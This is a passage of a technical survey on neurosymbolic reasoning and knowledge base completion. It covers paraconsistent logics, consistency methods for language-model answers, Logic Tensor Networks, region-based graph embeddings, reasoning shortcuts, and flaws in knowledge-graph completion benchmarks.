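A conclusion follows if there is evidence for it whenever there is evidence for every premise. This blocks the argument that Paris is in Peru. If there is evidence both for and against "b smokes", then there is evidence for "b smokes or Paris is in Peru" and for "b does not smoke". There is none for "Paris is in Peru", so the last step of the argument fails. Graham Priest's *The Logic of Paradox* (1979) uses three values, without "neither", and blocks the argument in the same way. Logics that block explosion are called paraconsistent.

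These logics severely limit knowledge completion. If we read "if i smokes, i has cancer" as "i does not smoke, or i has cancer", we can no longer conclude from it that a smoker has cancer. There might be evidence both for and against "i smokes", and the evidence against would be enough to satisfy the rule, whether or not i has cancer, so we can't use the rule to predict anything about anyone.

A common way to recover such inferences is to treat a rule as a one-way instruction that adds evidence for the conclusion when there is evidence for the premise. In the first group, this repeats the earlier chain of deductions, and the ten recorded facts that the chain contradicted end up with evidence both for and against them. In the second group, i has cancer, and there is no evidence either way for k. But this method also concludes that j has cancer, because i's smoking spreads to j. Since j has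 no health record that could contradict this conclusion, it looks sound even though it depends on a contradicted statement.

Paraconsistent reasoning can be done with existing software. Nentidis and colleagues describe a version with an extra negation, which its developers translated into classical logic and ran on an ordinary reasoner. LNN's bounds can also represent all four values, with [0, 1] for "neither" and contradictory bounds for "both". In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic with a language model as the source of facts. They ask the model separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it, and the logic prevents contradictory answers from making everything provable.

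The methods can be compared on the smokers example:

| Method | Facts kept in the first group | "i has cancer" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One smallest repair | 40 of 44 | Yes or unknown, depending on the repair | Justifying the choice of repair |
| Agreement of all smallest repairs | 35 | Unknown | The number of repairs can grow exponentially |
| Facts in every maximal repair | 22 | Unknown | Fast in simple rule languages |
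| Constraint layer | At most 40, after a repair | Depends on the repair | Compiling the rules into a circuit |
| Evidence for and against, one-way rules | 44 | Yes | Contradictions spread along the rules |
| Default rules | 44 | Yes | Checking consistency |

A single repair gives the most definite answers but hides that other repairs were possible. The four-valued method shows every contradiction, but it marks ten statements as contradictory when four deletions would be enough, and it doesn't mark "a smokes", which may be the error. Default rules lose the least for the smokers, where the most likely fault is an overstated rule.

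### Contradictory answers from language models

A language model can contradict itself even without a knowledge base, for instance by answering that a swallow is a bird and that it isn't an animal. BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a model's yes-or-no answers and compares them with hand-written rules. A MAX SAT solver then flips some of the answers, balancing the model's confidence in each answer against the weights of the rules. The system also adds relevant stored answers to later questions as context.

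Their later system, REFLEX (2023), needs no hand-written rules. The model generates reasons for and against each possible answer, REFLEX links them into a network of statements, and a solver finds the most consistent set. This made the answers more consistent without making them less accurate overall. However, greater consistency isn't evidence of truth, because a solver that relies on the model's confidence will keep a high-confidence error and flip a low-confidence correct answer.

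Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025), instead train the model with a semantic loss. The trained model gives more consistent answers without a solver, including about some facts it hadn't trained on. As with other losses, training makes contradictions rarer but can't exclude them.

### Rules that a language model drafts

Writing the rules is often the bottleneck, because it takes an expert. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models could write them from a description in ordinary English. They gave each model the list of variables and their meanings, asked for a logical formula, and compared the outputs that formula permits with those an expert's formula permits. The score, F1, is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

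The best of the eleven open-weight models tested, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.79 on a new benchmark of 18 tasks and 0.96 on a set of logic puzzles, but only 0.32 on harder combinatorial problems. More detailed descriptions raised the average score on the new benchmark from 0.33 to 0.46, so the expert still has work to do in writing a good description.

They then put the drafted formulas into semantic probabilistic layers. With its best settings, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, while two smaller models failed on six and seven tasks. Five of the 13 failures were degenerate formulas, such as unsatisfiable ones, which a solver can detect before training. Most of the usable formulas permitted the same outputs as the expert's, and on average the predictions were nearly as good as those made with the expert's formulas. On two image-recognition tasks, F1 fell by 0.06 to 0.09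 even though the formulas were equivalent to the expert's, so the losses must have another cause.

Some mistakes in the drafted formulas did more harm than others. One formula for a path-finding task permitted 75% more outputs than it should have, but F1 fell by no more than 0.03 because the network could learn from the data to avoid the extra outputs. A formula for a visual puzzle excluded 98% of the valid outputs, and F1 fell by 0.11, since no amount of data can restore a correct answer that the layer forbids.

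This benchmark tests whether a model translates a description faithfully, not whether the description is true. If a model turned "smoking causes cancer" into "whoever smokes has cancer", a check for unsatisfiable rules would accept the formula because it is satisfiable. Comparing the formula with the records of f and g would expose the problem, unless someone had already deleted those records to make the data consistent.

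## What follows from a learned knowledge base

After training, a network like the 2016 one has a value for each of the 224 basic statements about the fourteen people, about 160 of which nobody recorded. These values all look alike, but they come from different sources:

- Deduction: the record that i is a friend of m and the symmetry rule together imply that m is a friend of i.
- Similarity: the network trained on the facts alone predicted that c and g were both friends of b, because their vectors were similar.
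- Chance: the value of 0.34 for "k has cancer" is only one of many that would have satisfied the knowledge base equally well.

The knowledge base guarantees only the deduced friendship. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what holds in every acceptable grounding, not just the one that training happened to produce.

### Consequence to a degree

In classical logic, a statement follows from a knowledge base if it is true in every model. Badreddine and colleagues adapt this definition to Real Logic. Since the satisfaction of a knowledge base rarely reaches exactly 1, they choose a threshold q between 0.5 and 1 and count any value of at least q as true. A formula φ follows from a knowledge base K if

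for every θ: SatAgg(K) ≥ q implies G_θ(φ) ≥ q

A formula follows from the knowledge base if every grounding that satisfies the knowledge base to degree q also satisfies the formula to degree q. Neither "k has cancer" nor its negation follows, because among the groundings that break no rule, some make "k has cancer" true and others make it false.

The threshold weakens ordinary deduction slightly. Suppose "i smokes" and "if i smokes, i has cancer" both have the value 0.95. The Łukasiewicz implication then guarantees a value of only 0.90 for "i has cancer", and Reichenbach's guarantees 0.947. Both fall short of the threshold q = 0.95. In a longer chain of such rules, the Łukasiewicz guarantee drops by 0.05 at each step, while the Reichenbach guarantee never drops below 0.947.

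Averaging has a larger effect. The definition sets a minimum for the satisfaction of the whole knowledge base, but not for each formula. With the mean of the error at p = 2, if one of 100 formulas has a truth value of 0.5 and the others have 1, the satisfaction is still 0.95. So a recorded fact may not follow from the knowledge base that contains it, unless other formulas support it.

### Searching for a counterexample

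Nobody can check infinitely many groundings, so a simple substitute is to train the network, perhaps several times, and query the formula after each run. Badreddine and colleagues show how this can go wrong by asking whether A follows from the single formula "A or B" at q = 0.95. A does not follow, because B alone can make the formula true.

With the product operators, "A or B" has the value a + b − ab. Its slope is 1 − b with respect to a and 1 − a with respect to b. Both a and b start at 0, so they rise together until they reach 1. All ten training runs ended there, which wrongly suggests that A follows from "A or B".

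The ten runs agree because they all start from the same point. If A had started at 0.2 and B at 0.6, small gradient steps would have taken B to 1 and left A at about 0.31, which is enough to refute the claim. But a network with hundreds of parameters has too many possible starting points for trying a few of them to be a reliable test.

Badreddine and colleagues therefore recommend searching for a counterexample. The optimiser minimises the formula's value plus a penalty that applies whenever the knowledge base's value falls below q. In their example, the penalty is ten times the shortfall. The optimiser first raises the values of A and B until "A or B" is true enough, then lowers A while raising B to compensate. It ends with A at 0 and B at 1, so A doesn't follow from "A or B".

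A counterexample proves that a formula doesn't follow from the knowledge base. If gradient descent finds none, the formula may still not follow, because the search can get stuck before it reaches a counterexample. Badreddine and colleagues only assume that the formula follows in that case.

In the smokers example, the network was queried only after training. The truth value of "Whoever has cancer smokes" approached 1, but the formula doesn't follow from the knowledge base. If k, a non-smoker, had cancer, every rule would hold as well as before, since no rule forbids cancer in non-smokers. With p = 5, the setting used for queries, this single exception lowers the formula's value from 1 to 0.41.

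### How explosion returns

Sometimes no grounding satisfies the knowledge base to degree q. Every formula then follows, because no grounding can be a counterexample. This amounts to the classical principle of explosion, by which a contradiction entails every formula, except that the knowledge base only has to be unsatisfiable to degree q. Badreddine and colleagues include this case in their procedure without comment.

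With the Łukasiewicz operators, the three contradictory statements about f can't all have truth values above two-thirds. No grounding gives all three a value of at least 0.95, so at that threshold these statements alone entail both "k has cancer" and "k does not have cancer".

A threshold of 0.6 prevents the explosion. If SatAgg is the minimum, each of the three statements about f then follows from the three together, but "f has cancer" doesn't, because its value can be at most 0.4. "f smokes" and "if f smokes, f has cancer" therefore no longer lead to the usual conclusion. Four-valued logic has the same drawback.

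If SatAgg is an average, adding facts that have nothing to do with f or with each other can also end the explosion, for example when SatAgg is the arithmetic mean and q is 0.95.

| Formulas, including the three about f | Highest possible satisfaction | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | Everything |
| 19 | 0.947 | Everything |
| 20 or 21 | 0.950 or 0.952 | All the unrelated facts |
| 22 or more | 0.955 or higher | None of the unrelated facts |

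With 22 formulas, the errors may add up to 1.1. The contradiction accounts for 1, and the remaining 0.1 can lower any one unrelated fact to 0.90. The definition is therefore useful only for knowledge bases of 20 or 21 formulas. With the mean of the error at p = 2, the only useful size is 134 formulas. Using the minimum for SatAgg would keep recorded facts among the consequences, but one contradiction would cause an explosion at q = 0.95 in a knowledge base of any size.

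### How well LTN deduces

In *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, Bianchi and Hitzler (2019) tested how many correct conclusions an LTN reaches in practice. They queried the network after training and counted any value above 0.5 as "yes".

The first knowledge base was a small taxonomy in which, for example, a cat is a kind of feline. The network received only the direct links and three rules: the relation is transitive, nothing is a kind of itself, and no two classes are kinds of each other. It had to work out the indirect links, such as the link from cat to animal. The second knowledge base covered 17 people and 22 parent-child links. The network received no facts about ancestors, only rules such as "every parent is an ancestor" and "if a is an ancestor of b and b is a parent of c, then a is an ancestor of c".

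The table covers only links that require at least two steps. Some of the counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Correct links found | Wrong links added | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | 32 of 58 | 36 | 0.51 |
| Ancestors, six rules | 22 of 24 | 25 | 0.62 |
| Ancestors, eight rules | 19 of 24 | 10 | 0.72 |

These results come from the best of many configurations. In the taxonomy test, the network reproduced every link it was given but missed nearly half of those it had to infer. Its overall accuracy was 89%, compared with 85% for always answering "no".

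The two additional rules in the last row were that an ancestor's ancestor is an ancestor and that a parent's parent is an ancestor. The six original rules already yield every ancestor that these two do, so a deductive program would have found the same links with or without them. LTN made fewer mistakes with them but missed three more links. Its conclusions therefore depend on how the rules are written as well as on what they imply.

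The wrong links are harder to judge. The network often concluded that a cat is a kind of bird, which Bianchi and Hitzler count as an error, although none of the three rules excludes it. The test treats every link that can't be derived from the facts and rules as false, but the network can give either answer for those links. Bianchi and Hitzler suspect that missing knowledge causes such mistakes, and a rule that separates mammals from birds would supply it. The 26 missed links are clearer failures, since the facts and rules imply them.

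The best network for the taxonomy had a satisfaction of 0.99. The figure shows two dozen classes, so the transitivity rule has 13,824 instances. This network used the arithmetic mean, so the rule can score 0.99 while 138 instances are completely false. Higher satisfaction went with smaller errors across the ancestor runs, but even 0.99 did not guarantee correct deduction.

Rules with several variables also took a long time to train. With thirty objects and thirty predicates, 5,000 training steps on an ordinary processor took 14 seconds for one-place predicates and 6,500 seconds for three-place predicates.

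### When similarity does most of the work

In *Complementing Logical Reasoning with Sub-Symbolic Commonsense*, Bianchi, Palmonari and colleagues later gave LTN a better source of similarity by replacing its random starting vectors with fixed ones calculated from text. Things that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. If the knowledge base records that a tiger is a mammal but not that a cat is, the network can infer the missing fact from the similarity of "cat" and "tiger". The rule that mammals are animals then implies that a cat is an animal.

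In one test, the systems received 1,400 true facts about living things and had to find 7,077 more. Applying the rules alone found 45% of them, all correct. The F1 scores for some of the categories were:

| Category | LTN with text vectors | LTN without them | PSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eukaryote | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Animal | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Mammal | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
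| Bacterium | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The top two rows are easy because everything in the data is a species and nearly everything is a eukaryote. In the other rows, the text vectors made a large difference.

In a second test, which included false facts as well as true ones, an ordinary network with the same text vectors but no rules scored 0.93 for mammals, while LTN scored 0.91. Similarity therefore accounted for most of the improvement. When the test covered things absent from the training facts, LTN did better on some categories, scoring 0.80 for fungi against the ordinary network's 0.64. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the rules may have helped there, but LTN also had a separate network for each category.

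They also queried new general statements. "Everyone born in New York is American", for which they had supplied no rule, scored 0.88. "No eukaryote is a bacterium", which is true by definition, scored only 0.73.

### Rules that hold for every possible vector

LTN evaluates a rule only on the objects in its data. Some embedding models can guarantee that a rule holds for every possible vector, including the vectors of objects not yet added. One way is to join the vectors of x and y end to end and represent each relation as a region in the space of joined vectors. The relation holds between x and y if their joined vector lies in its region. "Every parent is a relative" is then true for all possible pairs exactly when the region for "parent" lies inside the region for "relative".

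Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, used this picture to find out which rules common models can represent. Many models give each relation a table of weights M and accept a pair of entities with vectors x and y if xᵀMy reaches a threshold. They prove that if one relation implies another in these models, its table must be a multiple of the other's. Suppose "parent", "colleague" and "neighbour" all imply "knows". Their tables are then multiples of the same table, so at least one of the three relations has to imply another. For example, the model might have to make every neighbour a colleague. More training data can't remove this limitation. The tensor networks in the 2016 LTN are more flexible, but Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert note that such networks tend to overfit.

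Convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, can represent many more sets of rules. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert show that they can exactly represent any finite model of rules in which each condition shares at most one variable with the conditions before it. The spreading rule, "if x smokes and x is a friend of y, then y smokes", qualifies because its two conditions share only x. The cancer rule and the symmetry rule also qualify because they have one condition each. But if the facts contradict the rules, as they do for f, there is no model to represent.

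A convex region for friendship can't enforce both symmetry and the rule that nobody is their own friend. If a and b are friends, symmetry puts both "a then b" and "b then a" in the region. Because the region is convex, it also contains the point halfway between them, which represents a person midway between a and b who is their own friend. No recorded person needs to have that vector, but the rule still fails for a possible person. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert use a similar midpoint to show that convex regions can't always keep two relations from overlapping.

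An exact representation can also make similarity useless. In the proof, each object has its own dimension, with a 1 in that dimension and a 0 in all others. All objects are then equally far apart, so none of them is a better guide to k's health than any other. For some knowledge bases with n objects, convex regions need at least n − 1 dimensions.

### From boxes to ordering constraints

*BoxE* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) restricted the regions to boxes, which are easier to learn. Each object has a position and a "bump" that shifts the other object in a fact. A relation holds between x and y if x's position plus y's bump lies in the relation's first box and y's position plus x's bump lies in its second. A relation is symmetric if its two boxes are equal, and it implies another relation if its boxes lie inside that relation's boxes.

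BoxE can represent any finite, consistent set of rules about symmetry, antisymmetry, inverse relations, one relation implying another, two relations implying a third, or two relations excluding each other. Users can also force it to obey such rules, except those that contain a negation. When Abboud and colleagues did this with rules about sports, BoxE ranked missing facts better, even facts that don't follow from the rules and the training data. They warn that enforcing rules can multiply mistakes, because a wrong prediction leads to further wrong conclusions.

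In the smokers example, enforcing the cancer rule means placing the box for "smokes" inside the box for "has cancer". No point can then represent f as a smoker without cancer.

BoxE can't represent composition rules, in which two relations in sequence imply a third, such as "the brother of one's mother is one's uncle". An older model, TransE, represents each relation as a shift from one point to another, so it can represent this rule by adding two shifts. But the order of addition makes no difference, so TransE also implies that the mother of one's brother is one's uncle.

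Later models replaced boxes with parallelograms (*ExpressivE*) or octagons (*Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings*, 2024). Both shapes can represent a single composition rule, but sets of such rules are harder because the regions may also make unwanted rules true. For octagons, the known guarantee requires the relations within each composition rule to differ from one another, including in rules that follow from the set.

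Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024), in *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks*, proposed the model RESHUFFLE, which uses ordering constraints instead. A relation holds between x and y if certain entries of x's vector are at most certain entries of y's. These constraints can be chained. If an entry of x is at most an entry of y, which is at most an entry of z, then the entry of x is at most the entry of z.

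RESHUFFLE can represent a set of two-step rules if no rule in the set concludes a relation that appears as the second step of any rule. "If a is an ancestor of b and b is a parent of c, then a is an ancestor of c" qualifies, because no rule concludes that someone is a parent. The rule that two people belong to the same generation if their parents do doesn't qualify, because it requires counting generations to go down as many as one went up. RESHUFFLE can't represent this rule for families of unlimited depth, but it can represent any set of composition rules up to a fixed number of steps.

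Pavlović and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist but not that training will find them. The starting vectors are random, so the model may accept a false fact by chance, though more dimensions make this less likely.

In *CORE*, Zeng, Wang and Zhu (2026) returned to boxes but put them on a torus, where a region that crosses one edge continues from the opposite edge. This removes the boundaries that can obstruct training. They proved that CORE can represent one relation implying another and two relations jointly implying a third.

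### Satisfying the rules with the wrong meanings

Even a model that satisfies every rule exactly may have learned the wrong meaning for a predicate. Suppose the smokers knowledge base had friendships but no records of who smokes or has cancer. Symmetry and the spreading rule imply that either everyone in a circle of friends smokes or nobody does. Both rules would still hold if the smokers and non-smokers were swapped, so they can't determine whether S(x) means "x smokes" or "x does not smoke". A reliable record of whether one member of the circle smokes would determine which meaning is correct.

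This is a reasoning shortcut, like the swapped 0s and 1s in the dispute over independence. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes such shortcuts with the equation

β(α(c)) = β(c)

where c is the correct reading, α changes what the learned concepts mean, and β computes the output on which the system trains. If the output stays the same, training gives the network no reason to prefer the correct reading.

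*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* counts the possible readings before training. In one example, a network has to match four symbols, w, x, y and z, with the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, using each digit once. The intended reading is w = 0, x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, but the network knows only that w and z add up to 3, and so do x and y. Eight readings satisfy both conditions:

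| Digits for w and z | Digits for x and y | Number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3, in either order | 1 and 2, in either order | 4 |
| 1 and 2, in either order | 0 and 3, in either order | 4 |

Adding the label x = 1 leaves two readings. The paper reports four, which would be correct if symbols could share a digit. Labelling w as well leaves only the intended reading.

A simple way to check whether the rules fix the meanings of the symbols is to swap two digits throughout a valid reading. If the result is also valid, the rules don't fix the meanings. But the rules can allow several readings even when every such swap gives an invalid one. Suppose three symbols stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each is one more than the previous symbol, with 0 following 2. The valid readings are 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1, and swapping two digits never turns one of these into another.

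The 2026 paper therefore gives a program that searches all the readings and, if it finds more than one, adds conditions until only the intended reading remains. This can be slow, because deciding whether the rules fix the meanings is coNP-complete, like finding what holds in every repair. The analysis applies to LTN if one first extracts its rules, but it assumes that the intended reading satisfies all of those rules. The recorded facts about f don't meet that assumption.

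Labels can settle the remaining ambiguity. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of readings, but in the worst case someone has to label every ambiguous symbol. Without labels, the best response is again to give every reading the same probability. In the example with eight readings, each digit would then have a 25% probability for each symbol.

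## Measuring how well missing facts are filled in

Researchers usually test completion on knowledge graphs, which are large knowledge bases whose facts are triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Einstein, born in, Ulm). They hide some of the known facts, train a system on the rest, and measure how well it recovers the hidden ones. Whether i has cancer can't be tested this way, because i is an invented person and there is no known answer to compare with.

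### Ranking the hidden answer

For each hidden triple, the tester removes one entity, which leaves a question such as (Einstein, born in, ?). The system scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer, and the tester records the rank of the removed one. The tester then does the same for (?, born in, Ulm). FB15k-237, a widely used extract from the discontinued database Freebase, has 14,541 entities and 20,466 test triples, so a full test requires about 600 million scores.

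Three measures summarise the ranks:

- The mean rank is their ordinary average, so lower is better.
- The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if every hidden answer comes first.
- Hits@k is the share of hidden answers with a rank of k or better.

Suppose one system ranks three hidden answers 1st, 2nd and 10th. Its MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53, and its Hits@3 is 2/3. A second system that ranks all three answers 2nd has a lower MRR, 0.5, but a higher Hits@3, 1.

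| Ranks | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.53 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4.3 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first system is better on MRR and Hits@1, and the second on the other two measures. Gul and Bhat (2026), in *When Metrics Disagree*, report that such conflicts are common in published results and make it easy to quote only the favourable number. They compared seven ways of combining the measures into one score and found that averaging standardised scores was the most balanced. They gave each measure equal weight because the field has no agreed weighting.

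MRR also depends on the number of candidates. Random guessing gives about 0.23 with 14 candidates and 0.0007 with 14,541, so scores from different graphs are not comparable.

Many questions have several correct answers. In the smokers example, a's recorded friends are b, e, f and g. If the tester hides e, a system that ranks b, f and g above e has made no mistake, but e's rank is 4. In filtered ranking, the tester first removes every other answer recorded as correct in the training, test or validation facts (a third set, used for choosing settings). The rank of e is then 1. Nearly all published scores use filtered ranking.

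### Hidden facts that the training data gives away

For years, most researchers tested their systems on FB15k, also from Freebase, and WN18, from the English dictionary WordNet. Toutanova and Chen, in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* (2015), found that the training data already linked the two entities directly for 80.9% of FB15k's test triples and 94.0% of WN18's. The link was often the same fact in reverse. If the training data states that "feline" is a broader term for "cat", a system can easily recover the hidden fact that "cat" is a narrower term for "feline". A simple model that used only such direct links and the frequency of each entity had an MRR of 0.82 on FB15k, compared with 0.56 for the best embedding model they tested.

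In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) tested a program that uses only one kind of rule. It looks for pairs of relations that are nearly always each other's inverse, and answers questions by reversing known facts. They compared it with their own neural network, ConvE. The table gives the MRR of both on the two old graphs and on their replacements, whose makers had removed inverse relations.

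| Graph | Inverse rule alone | ConvE |
|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 0.963 | 0.943 |
| WN18RR (replacement) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| FB15k | 0.660 | 0.657 |
| FB15k-237 (replacement) | 0.010 | 0.325 |

The rule still works on WN18RR because some symmetric relations remain there.

Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, measured the effect on many systems. The embedding model RotatE had an MRR of 0.95 on WN18 but 0.476 on WN18RR, and TuckER had 0.79 on FB15k but 0.355 on FB15k-237. The order of the systems changed too. ComplEx had a much higher Hits@10 than the older TransE on FB15k (83.2% against 62.4%), but a lower one on FB15k-237 (42.3% against 47.5%).

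Akrami and colleagues also found other redundancy. In another graph, YAGO3-10, two nearly identical relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", account for more than 63% of the test facts, and RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on these and 0.304 on the rest. Some relations hold between every possible subject and object, as when every team in a sports league has the same playing positions. Akrami and colleagues conclude that nobody should use FB15k or WN18 any more. Even WN18RR, the replacement for WN18, contains test facts that no system can reasonably be expected to predict. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) notes that 212 entities in its test set never appear in its training set, which affects about 6.7% of the test facts.

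The smokers example could have the same problem. If someone entered every friendship in both directions and then hid "b is a friend of a", the answer would follow from "a is a friend of b". Such questions test whether a system applies the symmetry rule, and the 2016 network got five of twelve wrong, but they don't test whether the system can discover anything the knowledge base doesn't already imply.

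### Tied scores

Some systems give many candidates the same score, and the hidden answer's rank then depends on how the test program breaks ties. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that several neural networks owed their record scores to test programs that ranked the hidden answer above every candidate it tied with. Under that method, a system that gives every candidate the same score gets a perfect MRR of 1.

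The ties came from units in the networks that output zero for most inputs. On one question, the model ConvKB gave 8,520 wrong answers the same score as the right one. Sun and colleagues recalculated the MRR on FB15k-237 with the hidden answer in a random place among its ties, and again with it in last place:

| Model | Published | Random place | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 | 0.134 |
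| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

They recommend random placement, since a user faced with equally scored answers could only pick one at random. The score of a third model, KBAT, fell from 0.518 to 0.157 for a different reason. Its training program had accidentally used information about the test triples.

Ties also matter for rule-based systems. A purely deductive program labels every statement it can't settle "unknown", so its score depends heavily on where the tester ranks those statements.

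### Correct answers that count as mistakes

Filtering removes only the correct answers that the graph lists. In *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption*, Yang, Lin and Zhang (2022) give the example of a system that had to name the sports at the 1956 Summer Olympics. The test set listed two hidden answers, swimming and sailing, and the system ranked both 5th, for an MRR of 0.20. But the four sports it ranked higher (water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping) were also at those Olympics. When Yang and colleagues added the missing answers they found among the system's first thirty predictions, the MRR rose to 0.82.

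One might expect this to lower everybody's score equally. Yang and colleagues show that it affects good systems more, because they find more of the unlisted answers. Suppose a question has N correct answers that are absent from the training data, the test set lacks a share β of them, and the system recognises a share ℓ and puts those at the top in random order. The expected MRR is then approximately

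( ln(ℓβ(N + 2)) + 0.577 ) / ( β(N + 1) )

With 43 answers and 35% of them missing, a perfect system would have an MRR of only 0.22, and a system that recognises 70% of the answers would have 0.19. Random variation can easily hide such a small difference. Under the same conditions, a test needs at least 1,140 questions for a system that recognises 75% to score higher than one that recognises 70% in 95% of trials, and 28,500 questions if the systems recognise 71% and 70%.

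To check this, they generated an artificial family tree with 6,004 people and used a logic program to derive all 192,532 true facts. They then tested the same models against the complete facts and against an incomplete set. When a quarter of the facts were missing, some versions of one model had a lower MRR than a rival, even though they were better on the complete facts. The errors can also be systematic. If an earlier model of some type helped to fill in a graph, the facts still missing are those that this type of model predicts poorly. Other models of that type then predict fewer of the unlisted true facts, so the test favours them.

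As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues suggest also reporting a measure that falls more slowly with rank, such as 1/log₂(rank + 1). A rank of 5 then counts for 0.39 instead of 0.20, so a few unlisted answers at the top lower the score less. If the same system scores higher on both measures, the result is more credible.

### Top-ranked statements that are false

A rank compares a statement only with other answers to the same question. In the 2016 network, "l is a friend of k" had a value of 0.15, which amounts to classing it as clearly false, but nobody else in the second group had a higher value as l's friend. If the candidates came from that group, k would rank first or tie for first, and the network could get a perfect score on a fact it had classed as false.

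*On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues, 2018) points out another gap in the standard test, which takes every question from a true fact, so every question makes sense and has an answer. DistMult, a popular model, always gives a triple and its reverse the same score, so if it correctly accepts (Herbert Simon, nominated for, Nobel Prize), it also accepts (Nobel Prize, nominated for, Herbert Simon). The standard test contains no question about whom the Nobel Prize nominated, so this mistake doesn't lower DistMult's test score, but anyone who used the model to fill in the graph would add the nonsensical fact too.

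They therefore removed both ends of the triple, as in (?, born in, ?), and ranked all pairs of entities together. The table compares results on FB15k for three embedding models and RuleN, a program that learns rules from the data. The last column shows the results after discarding pairs of the wrong type, such as a city born in a person.

| System | One end missing, Hits@10 | Both ends missing, Hits@100 | Both ends missing, wrong types removed |
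|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 84.5% | 10.4% | 36.4% |
| TransE | 77.7% | 36.3% | 41.7% |
| ComplEx | 83.3% | 45.2% | 61.9% |
| RuleN | 87.0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

The first two columns measure different things, so comparing systems within a column is more informative than comparing one column with the other. When one end of a fact was missing, RuleN and DistMult scored almost the same, but when both ends were missing, RuleN found eight times as many of the hidden facts as DistMult. RuleN did benefit from the inverse relations in FB15k. On FB15k-237, ComplEx found 16.6% of the hidden facts and RuleN found 15.8%. Removing predictions with entities of the wrong type raised ComplEx to 21.8%.

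Unlisted true facts distort this test too. For one WordNet relation, only 18 of TransE's top 100 pairs were hidden facts, but at least 32 were true. Wang and colleagues don't think the distortion changes the ranking of the systems, because ComplEx had 99.

Adding missing facts and keeping false ones out are separate goals, so they need separate scores. *TRIAGE* (2026), a set of measures for knowledge graphs, defines correctness as the share of a graph's statements that also appear in a trusted reference graph, and completeness as the share of the reference graph that the tested graph covers. A system may get perfect correctness by adding nothing, and it gets perfect completeness by adding every possible statement.

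### False statements and calibrated confidence

A more direct test is to have a system classify statements as true or false. Knowledge graphs normally contain no false statements, so testers make some by replacing one end of a true triple with a random entity. The resulting statements are usually absurd and easy to reject. According to Wang and colleagues, most models classify at least 93% of such statements correctly.

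Safavi and Koutra (2020) made the task harder in *CoDEx*. They asked several embedding models questions and collected each model's top-ten answers that had the right type but were not in the graph. They then checked these by hand and kept the false ones, such as that Chopin was a conductor or that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO. Models that were nearly perfect on random false statements were 13 to 19 percentage points less accurate on these. Two outside annotators agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time on average, so doubtful labels may explain a small part of that gap. The smokers knowledge base has an unusual advantage here because it already records plausible false statements, for example about the twenty pairs in the first group who are not friends.

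Classification requires a threshold, and Safavi and Koutra used validation data to choose the best one for each relation. Scores used as probabilities must also be calibrated, so that about 86% of the statements with a score of 0.86 are true. Ranks don't measure calibration, because halving every score leaves every rank unchanged.

Checking calibration under the open-world assumption takes human labour. *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction* (2020) describes a practical procedure. The testers take statements missing from the graph that the model gives a confidence of at least 0.80. They ask people whether each one is true and compare the share of true statements with the model's confidence. This covers the predictions that someone would actually add to a graph, but not the true statements that the model wrongly gives low confidence. *BLADE*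 (2026) uses a language model during training to improve calibration.

### Predictions that respect types and rules

None of these tests measures whether predictions are consistent with what people know about the relations. *Sem@K* (Hubert, Brun and colleagues, 2023) measures the average share of a system's top K answers that have a permitted type. For example, "is the father of" allows only people at either end, so "Barack Obama is the father of the USA" must be wrong.

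On the smallest CoDEx graph, this measure and MRR favour different models:

| Model | MRR | Sem@10 |
|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.511 | 0.694 |
| CompGCN | 0.380 | 0.974 |

ComplEx ranks the hidden answer higher on average, but about three of its top ten answers have the wrong type. It is probably the better choice for a user who needs only the best answer. Answers of the wrong type would do more harm if the user plans to add several answers per question or pass them to a program that reasons with them.

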